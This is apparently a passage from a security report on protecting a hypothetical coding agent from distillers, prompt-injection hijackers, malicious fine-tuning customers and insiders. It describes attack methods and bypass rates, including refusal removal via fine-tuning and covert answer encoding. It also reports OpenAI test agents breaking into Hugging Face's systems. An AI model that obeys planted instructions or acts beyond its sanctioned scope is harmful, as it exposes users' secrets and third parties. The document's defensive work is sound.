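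The copiers got access through resellers that run large networks of fraudulent accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copiers' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

Individual requests looked harmless, so a filter that checked them one at a time had no reason to block them. Anthropic found the campaigns through patterns across accounts, such as repetitive questions. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent requests at coordinated times. A company that can afford to train large models can easily pay for accounts, but the payment records can reveal its involvement.

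Interface restrictions can do more against distillation than against theft of the weights, because the copier has to query the model for every answer. The fraudulent accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each. If Anthropic had closed every account after 100, the same number of exchanges would have taken 160,000 accounts. Filters also keep blocked answers out of the copier's training data. But these campaigns mostly sought reasoning and coding, which Anthropic can't block without losing its customers. It also can't take back answers it has already given, and it warns that the copied models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

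An interface can also reveal part of the weights. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) exploited a feature that let software developers see and adjust the scores a model gives to possible next tokens. For under $20, they recovered the entire final layer of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage. They estimated that doing the same to GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost under $2,000. The other layers remained secret, so the recovered layer was not enough to run a copy of either model.

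OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the attack harder. They could do this without inconveniencing most customers, who need only a model's text. Mender shows users no scores, so this attack wouldn't work on it. However, distillation needs only text, which Mender has to provide.

### Testing Mender's gate

Mender's owners could pay testers to try to get past its access checks. The testers might submit thirty applications with false documents or invented employers, and try every month to rent an approved account online. The owners should record how much time and money each success takes. If all thirty applications failed, the true approval rate for such applications could still be nearly 10%, by the rule of three.

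The owners should also give a few approved accounts to outsiders without telling the monitoring team, then count the days until somebody notices. Letting in one impostor in twenty may be acceptable if the monitors catch the impostor within a day, but not if they take six months.

Gating should protect Mender well against casual misusers, few of whom would send a passport to ask a forbidden question. It also makes misuse much harder for a skilled jailbreaker working alone, who would need a new identity after every ban. Gating works only if Mender checks the identity of ordinary users too, which would drive some of them away. The owners could compromise by asking for identification only after an account has triggered the filters several times.

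Access checks mostly add expense and delay for organized gangs and distillers, since both can buy accounts in bulk. A spy agency can probably get through any of these checks eventually, but the delay may still be useful. If open-weight models catch up in six or seven months, a front company that takes a year to set up will gain little from the model it was meant to reach, though it will be ready for the next one.

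Checking who can use Mender does little to stop an approved professional who decides to misuse it, though it gives investigators a name. It also doesn't stop a stranger who hides instructions in a bug report, and it can make that attack more dangerous. If an approved professional's copy of Mender reads the report and follows the instructions, the stranger gets the use of an agent without filters against hacking.

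## Outsiders who hijack an agent through what it reads

The stranger with the bug report uses prompt injection, which requires no account. An outsider puts instructions in a web page, an email or a file, and an agent that reads them may obey. NIST, the US standards agency, also calls this agent hijacking. It works because a model receives its developer's instructions, the user's request and the stranger's words as a single stream of tokens. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) explains that nothing reliably marks some of those tokens as commands and the rest as data. Most of the new attack data concerns coding agents like Mender.

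Filters against hacking don't help much, because planted instructions needn't mention hacking. A request to post a settings file on the discussion page looks like ordinary work. The hijacker also wants the victim's files, passwords or money, which no other model can supply. Protection against hijackers therefore stays useful even when a better open-weight model comes out, which can make a hacking filter obsolete.

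Tool allowlists protect more against this adversary than against any other. Even an attacker who completely fools the model can do only what the listed tools permit.

### A low rate and a hard limit

The best models now rarely follow planted instructions. iAfrica reported in December that in Gray Swan's tracker, attackers with 15 attempts compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5%. Anthropic's models did almost as well, but attackers compromised Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time.

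Repeated attempts also make these attacks more likely to succeed. Schneier (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* that a single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time, compared with 2.0% for 15 attempts against Claude Opus 5. If the attempts against Sol had been independent, the 15-attempt rate would have been about 38%. The lower measured rate suggests that Sol is more vulnerable in some scenarios than others, so an attacker who finds one of the weaker scenarios will probably do much better than the average.

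Tests that use a fixed set of attacks can also make a defence look stronger than it is. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a filter called PIGuard on an agent running the small model GPT-4o-mini. The filter blocked every attack in the standard set, but 28.0% of attacks succeeded once the attacker could adapt to the results. Human attackers adapt too. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports on a Gray Swan competition in which 464 people made over 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, and no model withstood them all.

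Suppose attackers make 15 attempts on each of 10,000 projects that Mender maintains, and the tracker's rates apply. They would hijack about 230 agents if Mender ran on the best model and about 9,430 if it ran on the worst. Each hijacked agent could leak a project's password if Mender can post any text, but none could leak one in a post if the software allows only a few fixed messages. On this risk, the worst model limited to fixed messages is therefore safer than the best model that can post anything. Willison makes a similar point in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* about products that promise to catch 95% of attacks, a rate he considers a failing grade in web security.

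A hard limit protects a system only if its value is well chosen. OpenAI used its automated attacker, GPT-Red, against an AI agent that ran a vending machine. According to The Hacker News' *OpenAI’s GPT-Red Automates Prompt Injection Testing to Harden GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026), GPT-Red got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, the lowest price allowed. The price limit held, but it was far too low to protect the owner. GPT-Red also got the agent to order a new $100 item, also for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order.

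### Drawing up Mender's list

The safest way to draw up an allowlist is to start with an empty one and add only the actions the job requires. For each action, the owners should write down what information it brings in and what it can change outside the agent. The table does this for Mender's four tools and for a fifth that customers have requested, which would fetch web pages so Mender could consult documentation.

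| Tool | Brings in strangers' text | Brings in private data | Has effects outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read files and bug reports | Yes, in bug reports | Yes, in private files | No |
| Edit a separate copy | No | No | Only when a person copies the edits into the project |
| Run tests offline | Yes, if the tests print it | Yes, if the test machine holds any | No |
| Post to the discussion page | No | No | Yes, immediately |
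| Fetch a web page (requested) | Yes | No | Yes, because the request can carry data |

The last row is easy to get wrong because fetching a page also sends information out. Whoever runs the website sees the address that Mender requests, and that address can contain a password. The owners could avoid this by downloading the documentation to their own servers in advance.

Two tools that are harmless alone can be dangerous together. Willison's "lethal trifecta" is access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An agent with all three can leak data after reading a single planted text. Mender has all three with just two tools, because its reading tool takes in both private files and strangers' bug reports, and its posting tool publishes whatever it writes.

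Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) allows an agent any two of the three properties in a session and requires human supervision if it has all three. Mender could follow the rule by splitting its work between two sessions. One would read bug reports and post replies without access to private files, while the other would read the files and make the edits without being able to post.

Meta's third property is wider than Willison's because it includes changing things as well as communicating. But Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes a diagram that labels every pair of properties "Safe", which is too generous. The attack on the vending machine needed only an agent that took input from strangers and could change prices. It needed no private data, so two properties were enough, unless the price list counts as a sensitive system.

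Some allowlist entries permit far more than their names suggest. Mender can edit the project's tests and then run them, so permission to run tests lets it run any program. Keeping the test machine offline limits the damage, and the owners should also keep passwords off it and wipe it after every run. Help Net Security describes a flaw in the coding tool Cursor that let attackers tamper with the agent's environment so that harmless-looking commands on the allowlist ran the attackers' code. The allowlist made the attack easier because Cursor approved those commands automatically.

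### Narrowing the details, and asking a person

An allowlist can restrict the details of a call as well as the choice of tool. Mender posts mainly to tell people how a repair is going, so the software could offer it four fixed messages, such as "fixed" and "need more information", and attach the chosen one to the bug the user named. A single free-text post could leak a 128-bit secret key, while a choice among four messages carries at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If Mender can post three times per task, an attacker gets at most six bits per task from the messages and would have to hijack at least 22 tasks to leak the key.

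Some work can't be done by choosing from a fixed menu. Code edits have to be written out, and a user may want Mender to explain an unusual repair in its own words. In those cases, a person should approve the finished edit or message before it is released.

Approval is a weaker limit than a fixed menu, because people miss things. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, warn that tired or overloaded people will approve unsafe actions. If Mender asked permission for each of forty tool calls in a repair, most users would soon click "yes" without reading. They would be much more likely to read two requests, one for the edits and one for any free-text post. Even then, a careful user could miss a flaw planted in 500 lines of edits.

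These rules are hard limits only if software enforces them. The owners could write "never post passwords" in Mender's instructions, but the model would read that sentence in the same input as the stranger's bug report and might follow the stranger's instructions instead.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) calls instructions alone "a weak defense" and describes a case very close to Mender's. A developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug, and the project contains text telling the agent to install unapproved software and disable a security test. In OpenAI's solution, the project's own rules block both changes, and the agent can propose a repair but not deploy it. The agent may still waste time or propose something harmful, but the harm doesn't reach the finished product. The rules must be stored where the agent can't edit them, which matters equally if a model tries to get around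 its limits without an attacker's help.

### CaMeL

Even with a good allowlist, a single model reads the stranger's text and also decides which tool to use next. CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, gives those jobs to two separate models. Willison (2025) explains it in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* with the example of a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a meeting reminder.

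1. A planning model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program that gets the email, extracts the address and sends the reminder.
2. Ordinary software runs the program. To extract the address, it calls a second model, which reads the email but has no tools.
3. The software records that the address came from the email, and therefore possibly from an attacker.
4. Before sending anything, the software checks a policy. If the address isn't one the user already trusts, it asks the user.

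Instructions hidden in the email can't add a step, because the program was complete before any model read the email. They can still make the second model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The two-model design Willison proposed in 2023 was vulnerable to this attack, and CaMeL's tracking and policies are meant to prevent it. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a policy is a short piece of code that checks a tool call and its details, then allows or denies it and gives a reason.

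CaMeL stops nearly all attacks in tests, but it also stops a lot of legitimate work. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but that CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks. Much of this loss comes from CaMeL's policy checks. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), Garby, Gordon and Sands ran CaMeL on simulated banking tasks. It completed 37.5% of them with the checks on and about twice as many with the checks off. It blocked every attack when the checks were on, but a few succeeded when they were off.

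The planning restriction lowers task success even when no policies are set. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) compared CaMeL without policies to unprotected agents on multi-step professional tasks. CaMeL reduced task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, so models that plan better seem to lose less.

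Both sets of results come from interested parties. SecureClaw and Garby's system compete with CaMeL, and Peters-Gill's study shares an author with CaMeL. But *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for a separate design. Without enforced policies, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 75.8% of tasks and resisted 62.6% of injections. With them, it resisted every injection but completed only 42.4% of tasks.

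### Later designs

Several designs from 2026 are more useful than CaMeL or cost less. SecureClaw completed 59 of the 97 harmless tasks, about twice as many as CaMeL. *Kairos* (2026), which enforces security where an agent's actions reach outside systems, completed 84.6% of harmless tasks with one model, compared with 87.0% for the same agent without protection. But on more open-ended work under attack, its success rate was 37.1%, compared with 55.5% without protection.

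Garby and colleagues' agent, Randori, uses a plan that can specify in advance which untrusted data is acceptable for which purpose. It completed about twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its policies on, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

*CapLite* (2026) completed as many tasks under attack as CaMeL, only about 29%, but used less than a fifth of the tokens. It let through none of 13,935 attacks, while CaMeL let through 20. Progent, which is less strict, completed 40.6% of tasks but let through 676 attacks. The extra tasks are probably not worth the added risk for an agent that can spend money, but they may be for one that can only post a status message.

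### What a fixed plan can't stop

Randori's two failures show the clearest limit of this approach. In both, the user told the agent to read a file and make whatever payment it specified, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Tracking where data came from can't help when the user has asked the agent to follow the instructions in that data. Ma and colleagues found the same weakness more widely, with attacks succeeding much more often when the user named no action and left the agent to follow the text. Mender's users would therefore be safer asking it to fix the crash on the payment page than asking it to follow the latest bug report.

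An attacker can also supply false information without adding a step to the agent's plan. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, an assistant emails a user's schedule to their boss. Text planted in the calendar can change the email's contents but not its recipient. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer's screen, where it kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. The plan needed many branches to cover whatever might appear on the screen, and a fake pop-up could send the agent down a branch that led to a malicious site.

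Protection can also fail when one agent passes text to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues linked three agents, each running CaMeL, and asked them to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. Planted text from a database reached the third agent as part of its instructions, and that agent also emailed the applicants' data to an outsider. In a larger test, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0% when the agents also had to pass untrusted text through a separate channel. If Mender's owners split its work into two sessions, they would need a similar channel between the sessions.

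CaMeL also depends on people writing correct policies, and information can still leak through side channels or combinations of individually permitted steps (*SoK*, 2026). Garby and colleagues found gaps in CaMeL's tracking, including one that could let an attacker extract a secret one bit at a time.

Mender couldn't adopt all of CaMeL's design, because nobody can plan a repair before looking at the code. But it could use part of it to handle bug reports from strangers. A second model without tools would read each report and return only a file name from the project's own list, a line number and one of twenty error types. The main model would never receive the report's text, so no instructions in the report could reach it. It would lose some useful detail, and a false report could still lead it to the wrong file. Strangers' text could also still reach it through the code if the project accepts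 outside contributions.

### Testing with the model already lost

Mender's owners can test the allowlist without knowing how to hijack the model. They should have a security tester take the model's place for a day and write tool calls directly, in a project that contains a fake password. The tester tries to get the password out, damage something outside the separate copy, or reach another customer's project. The owners should record what OpenAI calls the "maximum completed effect", the worst thing the tester completes before another person or program has to make a decision. They should repeat the test on the copy that approved security professionals use, and whenever they add a tool.

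A second test should measure how often attackers who adapt can hijack the real model, given 1, 15 and 100 attempts. The first test's result determines how much this rate matters. If the tester can publish the password, even a 2% hijack rate is too high for a service with a million users. If the worst the tester can do is post "fixed" under an unfixed bug, the owners can accept a much higher rate while they look for a better model.

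## Fine-tuning customers

A fine-tuning customer can pay the company to change the model, while jailbreakers and hijackers must use it as it is. A bank might want Mender to follow the bank's coding style, or to learn a programming language that few others use. The bank uploads example requests with the answers it wants. The company trains a copy of the model on them and runs that copy on its own servers. The bank uses the copy through Mender's interface and never holds the weights.

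Google runs such a service for its Gemini models. According to Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*, customers choose a model and upload a file of examples (Google recommends at least 100 to 500). They can also adjust a few settings, such as the number of training passes through the file. When the job finishes, Google runs the tuned model and gives customers an online address for using it.

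Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the goal of such training as finding the change in the weights, Δ, that maximizes

Σ log p(aᵢ | qᵢ; θ + Δ)

Here θ is the original weights, qᵢ is the i-th uploaded request and aᵢ is the answer the customer wants. The sum is highest when the fine-tuned model is very likely to give all of the customer's answers. Nothing in it rewards the model for continuing to refuse harmful requests, so fine-tuning can weaken those refusals even if nobody intends it.

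Fine-tuning doesn't affect Mender's filters or tool allowlist, but it can remove the model's refusals, which stop some of the requests that the filters miss. Suppose the filters miss 5% of forbidden requests and the model refuses 89% of those, in line with Claude Opus 5's record on malicious coding requests. Then 0.55% of forbidden requests get an answer. If a customer tunes the refusals away, that share rises to 5%, about nine times as high. A filter that reads the model's activations, as Fable 5's does, might also work less well on a tuned copy, because new weights produce different activations.

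### Where the company can check

The company can check the uploaded data before training, the finished model before the customer gets it, and each exchange once the customer starts using it.

A provider can check what a customer's training data says, but not what the model will learn from it. Kazdan, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *No, of course I can!* that OpenAI's fine-tuning service blocked openly harmful training data. However, OpenAI's moderation tool flagged only 60% of a set of prompts that were nearly all harmful, and it also flagged almost 10% of an ordinary public training set.

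The company has even less to check if the customer tunes by reinforcement learning. The customer supplies questions and a rule for scoring answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely (Google Cloud, *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models*). There are no example answers to inspect, so the company has to work out what the scoring rule would encourage.

Testing the finished model with questions should catch one that has simply stopped refusing harmful requests, including one that an honest customer has damaged by accident. It can miss a model that misbehaves only when the customer addresses it in a particular way. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, found that some maliciously tuned models looked fairly safe on standard harmful questions but answered them once the testers knew how to ask.

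Filters on live use screen the actual requests and answers, so they may catch attackers who passed both earlier checks. They have the same weaknesses here as against jailbreakers. Kazdan and colleagues report in the 2026 version of their paper that their attack produced harmful answers that evaded filters. When they put an off-the-shelf filter around several open-weight models, the attack still succeeded 31 to 47% of the time. Stricter monitoring may help, though. Two older attacks on GPT-4o produced fewer harmful answers than the model gave without fine-tuning, and Kazdan's team suspect this is because OpenAI moderates tuned models more strictly.

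### Results on commercial models

In 2023, Qi and colleagues undid the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten examples, for less than $0.20. The tuned model followed nearly any harmful instruction, including kinds the examples didn't cover. Fine-tuning on popular harmless datasets also weakened its safeguards, but less. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a policy brief on this work, concluded that a closed model that customers can fine-tune is much closer in risk to an open one than regulators tended to assume.

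Companies now often screen the training data that customers upload, but the screening hasn't stopped determined attackers. In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) removed the safeguards from GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku. Google's service didn't screen the training data at all. The researchers scored each model's answers to 60 harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model answered and how specific and convincing the answer was. Their best attack scored close to 1 on nearly every model. A fine-tuning job cost $50 on average and took between an hour and a half and four hours.

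The models lost little of their ability in the attack. Three of the four OpenAI models that Murphy's team checked did about as well on a general knowledge test as before, while GPT-4.1 mini did worse. The team therefore advises companies to treat releasing any model that can be fine-tuned as releasing its "evil twin", which is just as capable and will help with anything.

Kazdan and colleagues spent about $85 on their attack. After it, GPT-4o answered 57% of harmful requests, up from 8.6%, and Claude 3 Haiku answered 72%, up from 1.3%. OpenAI paid the researchers a $2,000 bounty, and Anthropic acknowledged the vulnerability.

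All of these models are old, and the best filters have improved much since. The results are still good evidence that a customer can remove refusals cheaply, because today's models also store their refusals in the weights. They are much weaker evidence of whether the filters of late 2026 could contain a model that had stopped refusing.

### The limit on checking examples singly

*Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025) argues that checking each example and each answer cannot be enough, however clever the check. The paper assumes that the provider must allow harmless requests that contain harmful text, such as a website moderator asking whether a post is dangerous or a court asking for a translation of a threat. It also assumes that the model has several ordinary ways of answering the same kind of request.

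A model's choice among ordinary answers can carry information, just as Mender's choice among four fixed messages carries up to two bits. Fine-tuning can change which answers the model chooses, so a tuned model could pass forbidden facts to its customer through exchanges that all look normal. Each training example could have come from an honest customer, and each answer could have come from the original model.

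A check that scores each exchange separately gives identical exchanges the same score, whoever sent them. If an attacker's exchanges are individually indistinguishable from honest ones, a check that flags 1% of honest exchanges will also flag 1% of the attacker's. Making the check more sensitive raises both rates. The evidence is in the pattern across exchanges, as it is when a harmful task is split into harmless questions.

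Davies and colleagues tested the idea on OpenAI's fine-tuning service, using multiple-choice questions about explosive devices and copyright theft that OpenAI's rules forbid the model to answer. The service accepted their training data. Each version of their attack got GPT-4o to convey the right answer to 60 of 61 questions about explosives and all 39 about copyright.

The team then added two monitors of their own, one to detect broken rules and the other to detect anything suspicious. With both running, one version of the attack still scored 96.7% on explosives and the other 82.0%. Two attacks from earlier research fell to 34.4% and 16.4%, so the monitors worked against less careful attackers. Banning harmful text from the training data made little difference on the explosives questions, since versions of the attack that used none scored at least 96.7% before monitoring.

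The experiment is much narrower than the argument because it tested only multiple-choice questions with four options. Random guessing would get a quarter of them right, and picking an option is much easier than writing out instructions. The team describe how the attack might produce free text, but they didn't test this, and they don't consider the attack the most practical one available. By a common estimate, English carries about one bit per character, so a page of 3,000 characters would take about 1,500 exchanges at two bits an answer. That many odd exchanges from one account would give the company a pattern to look for.

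The argument also wouldn't apply to a company that blocked every request containing harmful text, because the first assumption would then be false. Mender couldn't do this, because it has to read bug reports to repair flaws, and those reports often describe attacks.

### Auditing the whole job

Davies's limit doesn't apply to a check that considers all the evidence together. Egler and colleagues built an auditing agent that does this. It reads the uploaded data and tests the original and tuned models with the same questions. It can also run 330 harmful prompts, reworded to suit anything odd it found in the data. It then rates the job's risk from 0 to 10. The main version ran on Claude Sonnet 4, so a newer model would probably do better.

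The team audited eight maliciously tuned models and five harmless ones, 20 times each. They chose attacks that ordinary screening of individual examples doesn't catch. The table shows how often audits of the malicious models raised an alarm, at two levels of strictness.

| What the agent could use | Caught, with 1% false alarms | Caught, with no false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Standard harmful prompts only | 19.4% | 0.6% |
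| Uploaded data only | 23.1% | 18.1% |
| Data, and questions to both models | 20.3% | 5.6% |
| The same, plus prompts reworded to suit the data | 47.7% | 45.3% |
| All tools, including summaries of the data and running code | 56.2% | 6.2% |
| Ten audits with data and questions, then a reviewing agent | 50.7% | 49.4% |

The detection rates are fragile, because a 1% false-alarm rate over 100 audits of harmless models is a single false alarm. At that rate, one combination of tools had a detection rate of only 4.2%, and adding the ability to run code raised it to 56.2%. A jump that large suggests one or two odd audits can change the result a lot. Repeating the audit ten times seems to reduce this problem somewhat, which makes the last row the most promising.

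Some of the false alarms had a real basis. A model that the team tuned on Kashmiri text sometimes stopped refusing harmful requests, though its answers weren't very useful. Another harmless model had learned from insecure code written for teaching, which an attacker could also want. Mender would get many customers with similar data, because firms that train programmers routinely use insecure code.

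Egler and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can still often evade the agent. They also didn't test it on Davies's attack, which makes the strongest case for auditing whole jobs. The theoretical limit doesn't apply to such auditing, but nobody has shown that auditing catches this attack. Davies's team found that GPT-4o mini lost little accuracy when it learned versions of the attack with more varied answers, which should make the pattern harder to find.

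Even so, a detector this weak could be useful for fine-tuning, because there are far fewer tuning jobs than chat messages. Suppose Mender gets 2,000 jobs a year and ten are attacks. At the rates for the agent with all its tools, Mender would flag about six of the attacks and 20 honest jobs, few enough to review by hand. A simple audit costs about $1, while the average tuning job in Egler's study cost $120, so even ten audits per job would be affordable.

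The company also has to stop attackers from trying again. If each attempt had an independent 56.2% chance of detection, an attacker with three attempts would get at least one job through 82% of the time. If Mender closed the account after the first confirmed attack, the attacker would succeed 44% of the time and, if caught, would need a new identity to try again. Mender's owners can reasonably ask for registration papers, a named contact and a signed contract from a business that wants its own copy of the model.

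### What customers can tune in late 2026

Customers can tune few of the leading companies' recent models, and apparently none of the strongest.

| Provider | Models customers can tune | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Mainly GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | Existing active customers only, with no new jobs from January 6, 2027 |
| Google | Gemini 3.5 Flash and some older models | Google runs the tuned model, at 1.5 times the base model's price |
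| Anthropic, through Amazon | Claude 3 Haiku | Available in one US region |
| Amazon | Its own Nova models and several open-weight models | Amazon runs the tuned model |

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform in stages. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organizations that had never tuned a model lost access on May 7, and those that hadn't used a tuned model in the previous 60 days lost it on July 2. Customers' existing tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires the base models. One developer in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* wrote that only versions of GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were left to tune. OpenAI has scheduled o4-mini and the smallest GPT-4.1 for shutdown in October. OpenAI doesn't cite misuse as a reason, so the closure is weak evidence of how dangerous the company considers fine-tuning.

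Of the three leading companies, Google is the most open to fine-tuning. In August, it let customers tune Gemini 3.5 Flash by reinforcement learning as well as by example. That model is a generation behind Gemini 4, but it is much newer than any model customers can tune at OpenAI or Anthropic.

Customers can fine-tune Anthropic's models only through Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models. In July, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* listed one Claude model, Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024. Bedrock customers can use far stronger Claude models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, according to AWS's *Models at a glance*, but they can't tune them.

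Since February, Amazon has also let customers fine-tune two open-weight models, Qwen3 32B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models with OpenAI-compatible APIs* (2026). Attackers gain almost nothing from this, because they could download and alter the same models themselves.

### Mender's choice

Mender's owners could offer tuning to every business customer, only to vetted firms, only on a weaker model, or not at all. Before choosing, they should find out what an attacker would gain. They could give two red-teamers $1,000 each in tuning fees to remove Mender's refusals, then run the tuned copies on their 200 hacking tasks with the filters on. They should also tune copies on twenty honest customers' data and count how many refusals each copy loses. Tuning may also weaken a model's resistance to planted instructions,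 so the owners should repeat the hijacking test on those copies.

Offering tuning to everyone would bring in the most money and help customers whose needs are hard to put into instructions. The filters and allowlist would still apply, as long as the owners route every tuned copy through them. But if Murphy's prices hold, anyone with a business account could remove the refusals for about $50. In January, that would leave only the filters to protect Mender's 40-task lead over the best open-weight model, which solves 80 of the 200 tasks.

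Offering customers a weaker model to fine-tune avoids most of this risk. If its unrestricted version solves 70 tasks, a customer who removes its refusals gets less hacking help than from a free open-weight model. Honest customers would get a less capable assistant, though tuning might make up some of the difference on narrow jobs. The owners could offer a stronger model each time open-weight models improve. By June, when the best open-weight model solves 110 tasks, a model that solves 105 would be a reasonable choice.

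Vetting customers lets a bank or a hospital fine-tune the full model, and makes it harder for a banned attacker to regain access. It doesn't stop honest firms from accidentally weakening the model's refusals and then giving the tuned model to thousands of employees, so the model's owners would have to test every tuned model as well. A patient attacker could also get through vetting by setting up a front company, as with any other access check.

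Refusing to offer fine-tuning removes this adversary and saves the cost of audits. It also sends some customers to open-weight models, which they can tune and run without filters, though most of them are honest and would do little harm.

The best choice for Mender is probably to offer the weaker model to any business that passes an audit and keep the full model for vetted firms. The owners should open the full model to those firms only if the red-teamers' copies, with the filters on, solve no more hacking tasks than the best open-weight model.

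## Insiders

Customers reach Mender through a sign-in page, two filters and a tool allowlist. The company's employees build and repair all of these controls, and switch them off for testing. A malicious employee, or an outsider with an employee's login, is therefore already past most of Mender's protections.

Insiders can use an unrestricted version of the model, edit the restrictions that apply to everyone else, leak access keys or what they know, or copy the weights. Restrictions aimed at customers do little to prevent any of this. The unrestricted version has no filters, and an employee who can edit the filters doesn't need to get around them. A leaked key can give outsiders access to models that customers never see. Filtering a model's inputs and outputs doesn't stop an employee from sharing what they know or copying the weights.

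### Using the unrestricted version

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) cites a trial in which Anthropic used an unrestricted version of Mythos Preview to measure how much the model helped people with virology. Staff also get new models first. Anthropic's employees had an early version of Mythos Preview on February 24, six weeks before the company announced it. A malicious employee could have gained more from it in those weeks than later, when other companies' models had improved.

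Employees doing their normal work can use models without the restrictions that apply to customers. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal test of hacking ability. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, and all had "reduced cyber refusals", according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident*. They also ran without the hacking safeguards, standing instructions and automatic review used in OpenAI's products, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

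The test needed fewer refusals, because a model that refuses to hack reveals little about its hacking ability. But the test may not have needed to run without automatic review, since a reviewer that blocked only actions against computers outside the test might have prevented the break-in without affecting the scores.

Mender's unrestricted version completes 40 more hacking tasks than the best open-weight model in January but only 10 more in June, so its owners should guard it most closely just after a new release.

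### Editing the restriction

On May 14, 2025, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, someone changed the standing instructions for xAI's Grok account on X. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported that Grok then included theories about "white genocide" in South Africa in its answers. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduced a statement in which xAI said that the change was unauthorized and that whoever made it had circumvented the company's review process.

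xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" when Grok kept talking about "white genocide", according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. Engadget also reports that in February 2025, Grok briefly censored sources that accused Elon Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, and an xAI co-founder blamed an employee's unapproved change. Both explanations come from xAI itself.

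Requiring a second person's approval would have stopped the May change if Grok's servers had refused to load unapproved instructions. xAI already had a review process, but evidently someone could get around it. The company promised to add checks to prevent this, have a team watch Grok's answers around the clock, and publish the instructions. Publishing them lets outsiders spot a bad change, but only if Grok is running the published text.

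Filters and allowlists can be just as easy to edit. At Mender, an employee could change one setting to raise the request filter's blocking threshold from 70 to 95, or to add a tool that sends email, for all one million users. The employee could then leave the misuse to an accomplice with an ordinary account, so nothing in the employee's own use of Mender would look suspicious.

### Leaking a key

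Insiders can also expose a model to outsiders by accident. An xAI employee left an access key in code published on GitHub. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2025), the key gave access to at least 60 private or fine-tuned models. Some were unreleased, and some had apparently been trained on internal data from SpaceX and Tesla.

GitGuardian, a company that looks for leaked keys, alerted the employee on March 2. The key still worked on April 30, when GitGuardian contacted xAI's security team, and the code disappeared from GitHub a few hours later. If the key had expired after seven days, it would have worked for at most a week after the first warning instead of 59 days. A key limited to the models the employee needed would probably have exposed fewer than 60 models. Sending the first alert to people who could cancel the key might have ended the exposure that day.

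### What people carry out in their heads

An insider can't memorize a model's weights, which are far too large, but may be able to memorize the ideas behind it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), examines how companies can protect the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. Some of these fit into a few sentences, and experts at RAND's workshop said that even important ones could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. A training system with tens of thousands of lines of code is much harder to carry away.

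Such ideas can be valuable. From 2012 to 2023, the computing needed to reach a given level of language-model performance halved about every eight months, so a secret method that halves it again gives the recipient roughly eight months of ordinary progress. The recipient can also use the method in later models, but needs computers, data and engineers to benefit from it, while somebody who steals weights gets a working model.

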